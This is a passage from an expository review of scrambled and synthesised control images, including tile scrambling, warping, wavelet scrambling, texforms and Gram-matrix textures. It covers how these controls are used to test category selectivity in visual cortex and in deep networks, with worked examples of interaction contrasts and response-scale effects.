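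They measured those changes with a model of visual texture that describes an image by 2,457 numbers, covering the distribution of pixel values, the energy at four scales and four orientations, and correlations among them. They ran the model on 32 intact objects and on the same objects cut into 32 × 32 grids and shuffled. Then they adjusted random noise until its numbers matched those of an intact or a scrambled object. This gave two sets of pictures that showed no object, one with the measured features of intact objects and one with those of scrambled objects. Five people tried to pick the original object's name from four options. They did no better than chance with either set, but were right 93% of the time with the intact photographs.

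Ten people then viewed the pictures in an fMRI scanner. The lateral occipital cortex responded 33% less to the set based on scrambled objects than to the set based on intact ones. The FFA also responded less to the scrambled-based set, while the first three visual areas responded more to it. Comparing actual objects with scrambled ones produces the same pattern, even though neither set here contained anything recognisable.

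Averaged over the two hemispheres, the lateral occipital signal was about 0.88% above baseline for intact objects, 0.62% for noise with intact-object features, and 0.41% for noise with scrambled-object features. So a little under half of the drop from 0.88% to 0.41% occurred between the two kinds of noise, neither of which showed an object. The rest could reflect a response to objects as such, or to features that the model does not measure. The noise with intact-object features had irregular outlines, while the noise with scrambled-object features filled plain squares, so some of the difference between the two noise conditions may be a response to the outline rather than the surface.

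The next experiment avoids that problem because it used only real, intact objects. The experimenters averaged the 2,457 numbers over the intact objects to get a point o, and over the scrambled objects to get a point s. They then measured how far each of 300 new objects, with features f, lay along the line between the two points:

position = (f − s) · (o − s) / |o − s|²

An object at position 0 resembles the average scrambled picture, and an object at position 1 resembles the average intact one. The 16 objects with the highest positions looked smooth and the 16 with the lowest looked textured, and five people who sorted them by eye agreed. Another five recognised both kinds equally well. In the scanner, the lateral occipital cortex of 12 people responded 18% less to the textured objects. The FFA also responded more to the smooth objects, while the first three visual areas again responded more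 to the textured ones.

Tile scrambling therefore makes a smooth object measurably more like a rough one, because it adds straight edges and shortens and scatters the existing edges. A region that prefers smooth surfaces will respond more to intact objects for that reason alone. The study does not show that this is the whole explanation. Its participants were detecting a small dot, which probably weakened any effect of recognition, and the paper explicitly leaves open an additional response to objects. But the result matters for claims about face units, because a unit that merely preferred smooth surfaces would also prefer intact faces to tile-scrambled ones.

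### Warping the picture instead

Diffeomorphic warping avoids seams. A *diffeomorphism* is a smooth transformation with a smooth inverse, so it moves points without tearing or folding the picture. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, a study of how people perceive relations between objects, compares the process to expanding and contracting parts of a rubber sheet.

The warp starts from a *displacement field*, which gives the distance and direction that each point should move. The field is a sum of cosine waves with random amplitudes and phases. For a picture of width W, the horizontal displacement can be written as

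u(x, y) = Σ a_jk cos(2πjx/W + α_jk) cos(2πky/W + β_jk)

where j and k count cycles across and down the picture. A second sum, v(x, y), gives the vertical displacement. Each new pixel takes its brightness from the displaced position in the old picture: new(x, y) = old(x + u, y + v). The program then applies the same small displacement again to the result, and repeats this until the object is unrecognisable.

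The steps have to be small because a large one can fold the picture. Suppose the field is a single wave that shifts points sideways by up to A pixels and completes k cycles across a picture W pixels wide. Points along a row keep their order only if the shift changes by less than one pixel between neighboring pixels, which requires A < W/(2πk). For four cycles across 224 pixels, the limit is about 8.9 pixels. A single shift of up to 40 pixels would exceed it, and parts of a face would appear more than once, some mirrored. Ten successive shifts of up to 4 pixels avoid this because each is invertible, which makes the whole sequence invertible.

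Stojanoski and Cusack introduced the method in a 2014 paper, *Time to wave goodbye to phase-scrambling*. Gong and colleagues cite this paper for their objection to phase scrambling. In the notes to their program *diffeomorph*, Cusack and Stojanoski (2014) write that the method is meant to make pictures unrecognisable while keeping many basic visual properties similar. Unlike phase scrambling, warping keeps closed outlines closed and neighbouring regions touching, and the object still stands out from its background.

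Warping changes the average brightness and the amplitude spectrum, at least slightly, because stretching a region gives it more pixels and coarser detail, and squeezing does the opposite. It also turns straight edges into curves, which complicates comparisons between faces and houses. A unit that measured only curvature would prefer intact faces to intact houses, and this preference would weaken after warping because the warped houses would be rounder. The preference would also weaken in a unit that responded to meaning.

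### The same brain regions under two controls

*The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways* (Freud, Culham and colleagues, 2017) reports one fMRI experiment with tile scrambling and another with warping. Eleven people viewed pictures of objects and tools, both intact and cut into 4, 16, 64 or 256 shuffled pieces. Eleven others viewed the same kinds of pictures, both intact and after 1, 2, 4 or 8 warping steps.

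The researchers compared the two methods at three levels:

- **Low level.** They compared each distorted picture with its original pixel by pixel, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.70 for the shuffled pictures and 0.87 for the warped ones.
- **Mid level.** They measured how even the texture was, and got 0.98 for shuffling and 0.99 for warping. They also measured entropy, meant as an index of disorder, and got 1.07 and 1.02.
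- **High level.** They drew the tightest convex outline around each object and measured how far the object's edges lay from it. Warping changed this measure less than shuffling at every level of distortion.

The entropy figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers calculated entropy with a standard MATLAB command that uses only the histogram. Shuffling tiles cannot change the histogram, so the higher entropy of the shuffled pictures cannot come from the shuffling. It may instead come from the two experiments using different numbers of photographs. The pixel and outline measures do not have this problem, and they support the conclusion that warping keeps more of the original.

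For each voxel, Freud and colleagues fitted a line to the response across the five levels, from most distorted to intact. A steep upward slope means the voxel responds much more when the object is whole. With tile scrambling, the slopes in the earliest visual areas were downward: these areas responded more to the shuffled pictures, probably because shuffling added edges at the seams between tiles. The tile sizes make this plausible. The pictures appeared in a frame 4.5 degrees wide, so if they filled it, each of 64 tiles would be about 0.56 degrees across. Only about 1% of receptive fields half a degree wide would then fit within a single tile, and with 256 tiles none would.

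Activity in the lateral occipital cortex fell steeply as tile scrambling increased but much less as warping increased, so the region kept responding to warped objects that people could no longer name. The warped pictures were no easier to recognise. When participants named the pictures two or three weeks later, warping reduced accuracy more than shuffling did at the three strongest levels, although the comparison is imperfect because the tile group had seen every object at every level. The researchers concluded that this region represents the presence of a well-defined shape, not the object's identity. Regions on the underside of the temporal lobe, where the FFA lies, did not show this difference between the methods.

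Warping suggests that a coherent shape is enough to activate the lateral occipital cortex, even when the object is not recognisable. Tile scrambling alone might have led an experimenter to conclude that the region responds to recognisable objects. Freud and colleagues call their shape interpretation speculative because warping also preserved outlines and even texture better than shuffling did, and any of these could have kept the response up.

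Warping also changes responses in earlier visual areas. Yiling, Shapcott and colleagues (2023), in *Robust encoding of natural stimuli by neuronal response sequences*, recorded from area V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, in two monkeys viewing natural scenes and their warped and phase-scrambled versions. The neurons fired most for the warped scenes, whether the pictures appeared suddenly or faded in. Decoding the scene from the order in which the neurons responded was 83.8% accurate for natural pictures, 76.1% for warped ones and 68.6% for phase-scrambled ones. By this measure, warping preserved more of the information V4 normally extracts from a scene than phase scrambling did. However, V4 may send stronger input to later areas for a warped picture than for the original, so the control may change the strength of that input as well as remove the object's identity. The experiment used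 only three scenes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to faces.

### Scrambling orientations with wavelets

Wavelet scrambling removes the object's contours but leaves its contrast in place. A *wavelet* is a short ripple that occupies a small part of the picture, unlike the endless waves of a Fourier transform. At each location and scale, the wavelet transform gives three numbers, which measure the strength of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Koenig-Robert, VanRullen and Tsuchiya (2015), in *Semantic Wavelet-Induced Frequency-Tagging (SWIFT) Periodically Activates Category Selective Areas*, treat these numbers as the coordinates of an arrow and turn it in a random direction without changing its length. For example, (3, 4, 0) might become (0, 3, 4), which has less horizontal and vertical detail and more diagonal, but the same energy (25). Each place keeps its share of coarse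 and fine contrast, but the local orientations no longer join up into an outline.

Their technique, SWIFT, rotates the arrows smoothly, so that a film moves through scrambled frames and back to the recognisable picture once per cycle. Eight people watched these films in an fMRI scanner. Faces, scenes and, in some runs, objects were superimposed, and each became recognisable at its own rate. The first two visual areas responded steadily throughout. The FFA's response rose and fell with the faces and the PPA's with the scenes, while V3 and V4 gave intermediate results. A conventional localizer with 256-piece tile scrambles did not separate early from late areas as well. These results are good evidence that the wavelet method keeps the input to early vision fairly constant, but they come from three pictures per category, and the lateral occipital cortex showed no significant response to the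 objects.

A film that contains the original picture needs a control film that does not. *Toward understanding the role of visual hierarchy in flicker-induced time dilation* made its control film by running SWIFT on the frame least like the original picture, so the control never showed a recognisable picture.

Dinh, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala*, tested phase and wavelet scrambling on 26 neurons that responded most strongly to pictures of snakes. Both methods weakened the responses, but blurring the pictures did not weaken them significantly. They took the scrambling results to show only that the picture has to be coherent. They had not tested which features of a snake drive the neurons, and suggest trying a branch of similar thickness and colouring.

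| Method | Keeps | Breaks | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile scrambling | Every pixel value; edges, texture and parts that fit inside a tile | Outlines, larger parts and their arrangement; the position of each local feature | Straight horizontal and vertical seams; a rougher surface |
| Diffeomorphic warping | Closed outlines, neighbouring regions, a single object on its background; brightness and texture approximately | Familiar shape and proportions; straight lines and exact orientations | Curves where edges were straight; coarser detail in stretched areas and finer detail in squeezed ones |
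| Wavelet scrambling | The amount of coarse and fine contrast at each place; overall brightness | Local orientations, and so continuous contours and recognisable parts | Detail in orientations that the original lacked at that place |

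## Texture synthesis and texforms: controls that also keep mid-level features

Texture synthesis makes a control image by adjusting random noise until statistics chosen by the experimenter match those of a photograph. The control can therefore preserve much more than the amplitude spectrum, including which edges occur together and where fine detail coincides with coarse detail.

Experiments on mice show why matching the amplitude spectrum alone is not enough. In *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex*, 19 mice learned to turn a wheel for synthetic textures of rocks, scales, honeycomb or plants, and to keep still for scrambles with the same spectrum. In untrained mice, both the primary visual cortex (V1) and LM, a secondary area one step beyond it, responded more to the textures than to the scrambles. LM separated the two about twice as well, with a gap of 0.79 standard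 deviations compared with 0.41 in V1. A face-preferring unit that responds more to faces than to their spectrum-matched scrambles may therefore be detecting only texture.

### Matching the outputs of hand-designed filters

Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, developed a method that vision scientists still use. It has three steps:

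1. Pass the photograph through a bank of filters, each of which responds to detail of one size and one orientation. The version in Long, Konkle and colleagues (2016), *Mid-Level Perceptual Features Distinguish Objects of Different Real-World Sizes*, has four sizes and four orientations, which makes 16 filters.
2. Measure statistics of the filter outputs.
3. Take an image of random noise, measure the same statistics, change the pixels to reduce the mismatch, and repeat. Long and colleagues ran 50 rounds.

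An earlier paper, *Texture Modeling and Synthesis using Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 1999), sorts the statistics of step 2 into three groups. The first describes the distribution of pixel values. The second describes how well a filter's output at one point predicts its output nearby. The third describes how the magnitudes of the outputs, ignoring their signs, vary together across positions, orientations and sizes.

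The magnitudes matter because signed outputs add little to the amplitude spectrum. Multiplying the signed outputs of two such filters and summing over the picture gives a weighted sum of relationships between pairs of pixels, and phase scrambling already preserves all of those. Suppose a fine filter and a coarse filter give these outputs at four neighbouring points:

fine: 5, −5, 0, 0

coarse: 4, 4, 0, 0

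Fine and coarse detail coincide here, as they do at an edge, but their products sum to 20 − 20 = 0. Moving the coarse detail to the other two points (0, 0, 4, 4) would change neither the sum nor each filter's energy. With the signs removed, the sum is 40 when the details coincide and 0 when they don't. Matching this unsigned sum therefore forces the noise to develop something like edges, which phase scrambling destroys.

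### Matching correlations between network channels

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-designed filters with the channels of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. Write F_ip for the response of channel i at position p in one layer. For every pair of channels in the layer, they computed

G_ij = Σ_p F_ip F_jp

The table of these sums is called a *Gram matrix*. It is large when two channels respond strongly in the same places. Here is a layer with two channels and three positions:

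channel 1: 3, 0, 1

channel 2: 2, 0, 4

Then G₁₁ = 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, G₂₂ = 4 + 0 + 16 = 20, and G₁₂ = 6 + 0 + 4 = 10. Now move the last position to the front:

channel 1: 1, 3, 0

channel 2: 4, 2, 0

The three sums become 1 + 9 + 0 = 10, 16 + 4 + 0 = 20 and 4 + 6 + 0 = 10, the same as before, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum. But rearranging only channel 2, to 0, 4, 2, while channel 1 stays at 3, 0, 1, lowers G₁₂ to 2. The Gram matrix therefore depends on which features occur at the same position, but not on where that position is.

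To make a texture, Gatys and colleagues start from white noise and reduce the mismatch between its Gram matrices Ĝ and the photograph's. For a layer with N channels and M positions, the mismatch is

E = (1 / 4N²M²) Σ_ij (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)²

They add up E over the chosen layers, work out how each pixel affects that sum, and change all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the total.

The choice of layers determines how much of the photograph survives. Matching only the lowest layer gave images close to noise with the right amplitude spectrum. Matching all the layers up to the fourth pooling stage gave textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, although the method still failed on very regular structures such as brick walls. With an ordinary photograph of a scene, the result kept local patches and lost their overall arrangement, and the patches grew as more layers joined the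 match. Adding layers therefore works rather like enlarging the tiles in tile scrambling, but without the seams. (Jagadeesh and Gardner later scrambled the features of objects by synthesis.)

The match up to the fourth pooling stage involves about 852,000 numbers, more than five times the number of pixel values in a 224-by-224 colour picture. Gatys and colleagues call the model heavily overparameterised, and found that about 177,000 numbers worked nearly as well. The synthesised textures also keep some information about position, because VGG-19 surrounds each picture with zeros and some of its channels respond only along the border. One source texture had a yellow box in its bottom left corner, and the synthesised versions had one near that corner too.

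### Local windows and texforms

A texture computed over the whole picture has no outline, so a unit may stop responding to it only because the rough shape is gone. *Texforms* keep some of that shape. Long and colleagues made them with Freeman and Simoncelli's extension of the Portilla–Simoncelli method, which measures texture statistics separately in many overlapping windows, so features can move within a window but not out of it.

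Window size determines how much of the layout survives. With a single window over the whole picture, an edge from the top of a piano can end up anywhere, while windows one pixel wide would reproduce the photograph. Long and colleagues wanted a result between these extremes that kept the object's coarse form but made it unrecognizable. In Freeman and Simoncelli's model, the windows grow with distance from a simulated point of gaze, as receptive fields do, so Long and colleagues placed each object to one side on a grey background. Deza, Chen and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Accelerated Texforms* that only one to four windows overlapped each object. The model also roughly preserves a blurred version of the picture, which helps to keep the object's overall shape.

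The original procedure takes four to six hours per image, partly because the program synthesises a lot of empty grey background. Deza and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes by moving the simulated point of gaze outside the frame.

Long and colleagues used a search task to test whether the preserved layout matters. Thirteen people looked for a target texform among others, all the same size on the screen. Some texforms were made from objects that are large in real life, such as pianos, and others from small ones, such as keys. Each extra item slowed the search by 91 milliseconds when the other texforms came from objects of the same real-world size as the target, and by 79 when they came from objects of the other size. With textures made using a single window, the slowdowns were 113 and 106 milliseconds, and the difference was no longer significant. They concluded that the spatial organisation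 of the texture matters. That is plausible, but the evidence is modest, because the advantage only shrank from 12 to 7 milliseconds and a different group of 13 people saw the single-window textures.

### Checking that people cannot name them

The synthesis does not guarantee an unrecognisable image, so experimenters have to test the results on people. Long and colleagues told 30 online participants that they would see scrambled objects and asked them to name each one. From a larger set, they kept 60 texforms that people could hardly ever name. The average accuracy was 2.8%, even though they marked generously and accepted "stove" for a jukebox. Each texform drew about 22 different names from the 30 people, so they did not consistently look like some other object either.

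Deza and colleagues recommend repeating the naming test with any new method. In their experience, zebras and giraffes stay recognisable even under heavy distortion, probably because of their unusual coats. Dropping such pictures is necessary, but it biases the remaining set towards things with less distinctive surfaces.

The naming test measures recognition at the *basic level*, the level of everyday names like "cat" or "piano". A texform that people cannot name at this level can still prompt broader knowledge about the object. The same 30 people guessed correctly whether the original object was big or small 59.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Long and Konkle (2017), in *A familiar-size Stroop effect in the absence of basic-level recognition*, showed 16 people pairs of texforms and asked which was bigger or smaller on the screen. Participants answered 13 milliseconds more slowly when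 the sizes on the screen contradicted the original objects' real-world sizes, although nobody had mentioned real-world size.

Any check of whether people can recognize texforms has to match the category being tested. For a unit that supposedly responds to faces, the experimenter needs to know whether people can tell that a texform came from a face, even if they can say nothing else about it. For a unit that supposedly responds to animals, a texform that nobody can identify as a gorilla may still look like an animal. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* (Henderson, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes a related prediction that simple features may be enough to tell animals from vehicles but not one kind of bird from another.

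### Animals and objects in the human visual cortex

Large stretches of the human visual cortex respond more to animals than to inanimate objects, and neighbouring stretches do the reverse. The cortex is similarly divided between big and small objects. These divisions seem to reflect meaning, since a key and a cup look little alike except that both fit in a hand. Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, tested this by showing people texforms in an fMRI scanner. They used 120 pictures, 30 each of big animals, small animals, big objects and small objects, and a texform of each. People saw the texforms first so that they would not look for the original pictures in them.

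The texforms produced the same large-scale organisation as the intact pictures along the whole ventral pathway, which runs from early visual cortex to the object-selective areas. Cortex that preferred animals also preferred the texforms of animals. Curvature and the intermediate layers of a neural network both predicted the patterns well. The preference for animals in these regions therefore doesn't require recognising an animal. It could still depend partly on sensing that a shape was alive, since texforms don't remove that impression completely.

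The timing of brain responses to texforms suggests that the animacy and size distinctions don't come from slowly guessing what the objects are. In *Mid-level Feature Differences Support Early Animacy and Object Size Distinctions*, Wang, Janini and Konkle recorded EEG from 18 people and could decode both distinctions from responses to texforms as early as from responses to the originals. A decoder trained on texforms also worked on originals. Grootswagers and others found a contrary result when they showed pictures in rapid succession. With texforms, they could decode animacy only at the slowest rate, five per second, and couldn't decode size at all. Wang and colleagues suggest that rapid presentation adds interference from neighbouring pictures in the sequence, which their slower design avoided.

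Later work supports the animacy map more firmly than the size map. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* used intact pictures from 720 object categories and found the animacy map again in all three participants, but the organisation by size was more fragmented. Mid-level features probably do not fully explain animacy effects, since *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* reports that people process images differently according to animacy even when the pixels are identical.

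### Reading the same distinctions from monkey V1 and V4

If mid-level features carry these distinctions, areas well before the object-selective cortex should carry them too. In *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded from a few dozen sites per session in V1 and V4 while three monkeys viewed 240 pictures and their texforms. The researchers trained a linear decoder, which adds up the responses with fixed weights, to separate animals from objects or big things from small ones. They tested it on pictures whose original and texform versions had both been left out of training.

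The decoder could read animacy from both areas, for intact pictures and for texforms. It could also read size, except from V1 responses to texforms, where it succeeded in only 7 of 17 sessions. Decoders trained on intact pictures also worked above chance on texforms, and vice versa, but not as well as decoders trained and tested on the same kind of picture. At least part of the signal must therefore come from features that intact pictures and texforms share.

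Feedback from areas that recognise objects could have put this information into V1 and V4. Kramer and colleagues tested this by comparing the first 100 milliseconds of the response with a later stretch containing about as many spikes. Decoding was no better in the later stretch, which suggests that the information arrives with the initial input. The monkey data also corresponded to human judgements. One direction in the neural responses best predicted how well people had classified each texform's animacy, and another best predicted how well they had classified its size. Decoding animacy worked better along the first direction, and decoding size worked better along the second in nearly every case.

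This result matters for claims about single units because a linear decoder, like a unit in the next layer of a network, takes a weighted sum of its inputs. A unit with the decoder's weights would count as animal-selective because it would respond more to animals than to objects, even though its inputs would come from V1 neurons that each respond to only a small part of the picture. It would also respond more to animal texforms than to object texforms, so comparing the two would reveal its dependence on mid-level features. A lower response to phase scrambles could easily hide that dependence.

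Texforms are also limited as controls because they lack clear contours and three-dimensional shape. A unit that prefers faces only because it detects a crisp oval outline could lose that preference with texforms, which would make it seem to respond to meaning.

### Testing a network with a network's own textures

Testing a network with textures made from that same network is circular. The entry G_ii is the sum of channel i's squared responses over all positions. If the synthesis matches G exactly, this sum is the same for the photograph and the texture, whatever the channel detects. Even a channel that responded only to faces would fail the control, because the program would keep changing the pixels until the channel responded as strongly as before, so its failure would not be evidence against a response to meaning. But a single unit at one position could pass merely because its preferred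 feature had moved.

This guarantee doesn't cover layers above the matched ones, but they still receive matched features. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify objects from the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct label was among its top five predictions 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. These statistics discard the layout but keep nearly all the category information that the network uses. A picture with matching statistics might therefore look like a jumble to a person while the network still classifies it as a cat, so the experimenter should check the network's label as well as running a human naming test.

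Taking the features from a different network helps somewhat, though networks trained on the same photographs may well learn similar features. The choice of network also affects the control. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, 2026) computed Gram matrices from 12 networks for 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "blotchy". Grouping the pictures by their Gram matrices recovered at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information in the human classes. Networks that better predicted brain activity and behaviour in object recognition did no better. Wallis, Funke and colleagues report a close match to how textures look to people in *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features*. The two findings are compatible, because a model that copies one texture convincingly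 need not sort thousands of textures as people do.

Texforms made with hand-designed filters avoid the circularity because the filters are not learned from images. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) tested AlexNet on the fMRI texforms. They arranged its late features on a flat grid so that neighbouring points had similar preferences. The grid's map of animal and object preferences was almost the same for texforms and originals (correlation 0.93), and its size map was similar (0.85).

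Long and Konkle (2018), in *The role of textural statistics vs. outer contours*, compared how much of AlexNet's ability to predict human brain patterns several sets of control images could account for. Texforms accounted for a substantial part. Phase-scrambled pictures also did well in the early layers, while silhouettes contributed little there and overtook the phase-scrambled pictures only at the end of the network. An experimenter who used only phase scrambling to test a late layer could therefore mistake a response to texture or outline for a response to meaning.

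Random filters also avoid the circularity. Gatys and colleagues found that synthesis failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights, and concluded that learned filters were crucial. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) showed that learned filters aren't always necessary by producing good textures from a single layer of 1,024 random filters, each 11 pixels wide. Those filters are untrained, so textures made with them can't bring a trained network's categories into the control.

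## How responses are turned into a claim of selectivity

Testing a network with scrambled images produces one number for each unit and image. To call a unit "face-selective" from these numbers, an experimenter needs a rule for which units count, and usually an index of how selective they are. A poor rule or index can remove much of the benefit of carefully made scrambles.

### One study in two versions

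Lu and Wang (2025), in *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, applied the brain scientists' localizer to two networks of very similar design to find out whether learning from language changes how many selective units a network has. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and the visual part of the version they used is also a ResNet-50. Their revised version of the study, retitled *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, adds a ResNet that learned with language. This addition is useful because CLIP and the ordinary ResNet-50 also learned from different photographs, so a difference between those two need not come from language.

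The first version used 240 images: 40 each of faces, bodies, scenes, words, scrambled scenes and scrambled words. Lu and Wang recorded every unit's response to every image and compared the sets with t-tests. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the difference that random variation among the images would typically produce. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more (p < 0.05) to faces than to each of the other five sets. They applied the same rule to bodies, scenes and words.

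The last convolutional layer has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels, which makes 100,352 units. These are the proportions that passed in the first version, with the approximate number of units:

| Preferred category | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.20% (2,208) | 3.78% (3,793) |
| Bodies | 1.80% (1,806) | 2.50% (2,509) |
| Scenes | 0.81% (813) | 5.98% (6,001) |
| Words | 1.34% (1,345) | 2.69% (2,699) |

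The counts overstate the number of separate features, because each channel contributes 49 units, one for each position. ResNet-50's 2,208 face-selective units could come from as few as 46 channels. Its scene-selective units did cluster in a few channels, but the units for the other categories were more spread out.

Lu and Wang added the scrambles because they worried that edges, textures or spatial frequency might explain the selectivity. In their methods they write, reasonably, that the scrambles make a semantic explanation more likely, but in their discussion they claim that the scrambles guarantee the selectivity "genuinely reflects semantic processing rather than basic visual properties". They also point out that word-selective units appeared although ImageNet has no word categories. That result is interesting, but recognising other things could easily require a detector for fine, high-contrast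 strokes, which would also respond to words.

### The scrambled faces that were missing

The first version contained no scrambled faces or scrambled bodies, so a unit could count as face-selective without responding more to faces than to scrambled faces.

Suppose a unit measures how much of an image's contrast lies in coarse detail, and gives 0.8 for faces, 0.6 for bodies, 0.5 for scenes and 0.3 for words. Phase scrambling would not change these values, so scrambled scenes would also get 0.5 and scrambled words 0.3. As long as the values vary little from image to image, the unit passes all five comparisons. But it responds only to the amplitude spectrum, the explanation that the scrambled images were meant to rule out. A comparison with scrambled faces would have revealed this, because they would also get 0.8.

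The revised version used 144 intact images in each of four categories and 144 scrambled images in total, so at least 432 of the 576 intact images had no scrambled version. The revision's printed rule still refers to scrambled scenes and scrambled words. Using more scrambled images is an improvement, but it does not replace scrambling the faces themselves.

### What the fLoc images already control

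Some images in the first version and the intact images in the revision came from *fLoc*, a free localizer package that Stigliani, Weiner and Grill-Spector published in 2015. Its documentation, *Functional localizer experiment used to define category-selective cortical regions*, describes five kinds of image: faces, bodies, places, characters and objects. Each kind has two subcategories of 144 images, such as adult and child faces, or cars and string instruments.

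Each image shows an item on a phase-scrambled version of another image, chosen at random from the whole set. The images are also matched for mean brightness and histograms. A unit that responded only to overall brightness would therefore be unlikely to appear face-selective, even without a scrambled condition.

The scrambled backgrounds reduce the problem of spreading contrast, but the comparison is still between an object on a noisy background and noise alone. A unit that responded to *anything* standing out from its background would respond more to the intact image. And if an experimenter scrambles a whole fLoc face image, the resulting spectrum comes partly from the face and partly from the background, which might be a scrambled corridor. Scrambled fLoc faces and houses would then differ less from each other than scrambled versions of the bare faces and houses, which makes them a weaker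 check on what the face itself contributes.

Brain researchers who use fLoc normally define a face region by comparing faces with all the other intact categories, not with scrambles, and keeping the voxels above some threshold, for example t > 3. Scrambled images appear only as occasional targets in one of the optional attention tasks. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025) used fLoc in this way, with five intact categories and three participants.

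The package's makers strongly recommend including all five kinds of image, whichever region the experimenter wants to find, because more categories make a stronger test. Lu and Wang left out the objects, so their rule would count a unit as face-selective even if it responded 10 to faces, 12 to cars and 2 to everything else. Adding scrambled images does not solve this problem, because a scrambled scene lacks the features a face and a car might share, such as a closed outline and a roughly symmetrical front.

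### Matched scrambles in brains

A *matched scramble* is a control made by scrambling the same images used to test a category. A fully matched design has a set of scrambles for each category. *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features* (2015) used this design to locate several visual regions, with intact and scrambled versions of faces, objects, houses and scenes.

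Scrambled controls can reverse a conclusion drawn from intact pictures alone. Rossion and Caharel (2011), in *ERP evidence for the speed of face categorization in the human brain*, recorded EEG from 15 people who viewed faces, cars, and phase-scrambled versions of both. The P1, an early peak that begins about 80 milliseconds after a picture appears, was larger for faces than for cars. It was also larger for scrambled faces than for scrambled cars, so amplitude spectrum or colour could be enough to produce the difference. Without the scrambled pictures, the P1 result could suggest that the brain tells faces from cars within a tenth of a second by recognising them. The N170, a later peak, was much larger for intact faces than for intact cars, but was small for scrambled pictures and did not differ between scrambled faces and scrambled cars. Rossion and Caharel concluded that the P1 difference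 comes from low-level cues and the N170 difference from perceiving a face.

The FFA falls between these two. Rossion, Hanseeuw and Dricot (2012), in *Defining face perception areas in the human brain*, scanned 40 people with the same four kinds of picture. They first looked for areas that responded more to faces than to cars *and* more to faces than to scrambled faces. This rule was much like Lu and Wang's, but it used the right scrambled images. Six areas met it, including the FFA, which showed the largest difference between faces and cars. But the FFA also responded more to scrambled faces than to scrambled cars, so the researchers inferred that low-level cues produce part of its preference. The occipital face area, which is earlier in the visual pathway, looked more selective.

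The FFA passed both comparisons, so the rule alone would not have revealed this problem. The researchers found it only when they compared the scrambles with each other.

### The interaction contrast

A unit might have average responses of 10 to faces, 6 to houses, 7 to scrambled faces and 3 to scrambled houses. Its response to faces is the highest, so with enough images it passes every comparison in the rule, including the one between faces and scrambled faces. But the difference between its responses to faces and houses is 4 whether the images are intact or scrambled, so scrambling removes none of its preference for faces over houses.

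The *interaction contrast* measures the part that does not survive. Write F and H for the average responses to faces and houses, and SF and SH for the responses to their matched scrambles. Then

I = (F − H) − (SF − SH)

For this unit, I = (10 − 6) − (7 − 3) = 0. If it had responded 3 to both kinds of scramble, I would have been 4, and the features that the scrambles preserved would have explained none of its preference. If it had responded 5 and 3, I would have been 2, and those features would have explained half of the preference.

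The contrast also removes any drop that scrambling causes equally in both categories. The example unit's response falls by 3 when either a face or a house is scrambled, so the two drops cancel. Comparing only faces with scrambled faces would make the drop of 3 look like evidence of selectivity for faces.

Rekow and colleagues' once-per-second response already reflects the difference between faces and other pictures, so one subtraction gives the approximate contrast, 2.21 − 0.23 = 1.98 microvolts for their new photographs. It is approximate because the amplitude of a brain rhythm has no sign, so the 0.23 could reflect a small difference in either direction. Their results table includes a formal test of this comparison, which is better than reporting that one difference was significant and the other was not, because two differences of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of p = 0.05.

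A positive contrast has the same limit as any other lost response: a detector of roundness could produce one.

### The contrast depends on the response scale

Now pass the same unit's responses through one more step. Subtract 7 from each and replace anything negative with zero:

10, 6, 7, 3 becomes 3, 0, 0, 0

The contrast is now (3 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 3. The result looks perfect, with no response to houses or to either kind of scramble, but the calculation uses no new information about the images.

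Networks do this routinely. The layers in Lu and Wang's study end with a *ReLU*, a step that replaces negative values with zero, and the network learns how much to add or subtract before that step. The four numbers could easily be values of a weighted sum inside the network, with 3, 0, 0, 0 as the ReLU's output.

The problem is well known in other fields. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general result. If the category difference is plotted as two lines, one for intact images and one for scrambles, some rescaling that keeps the responses in the same order can remove the interaction when the lines do not cross, but none can when they do. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, which is about whether genes have different effects in different environments, makes the converse point that, with enough data, any non-linear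 rescaling of purely additive effects produces an interaction. *Discourse on measurement* uses memory as an example. Two influences can add up in the strength of a memory and still interact in the percentage of items that people recall.

The interaction contrast can depend on the response scale even when a unit has no threshold. Suppose a unit responds 12 to faces, 6 to houses, 4 to scrambled faces and 2 to scrambled houses. Scrambling cuts every response to a third, so the unit responds twice as much to faces as to houses in both versions. On the original scale, the contrast is (12 − 6) − (4 − 2) = 4, which looks like a clear effect of faces. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios become equal differences, it is zero.

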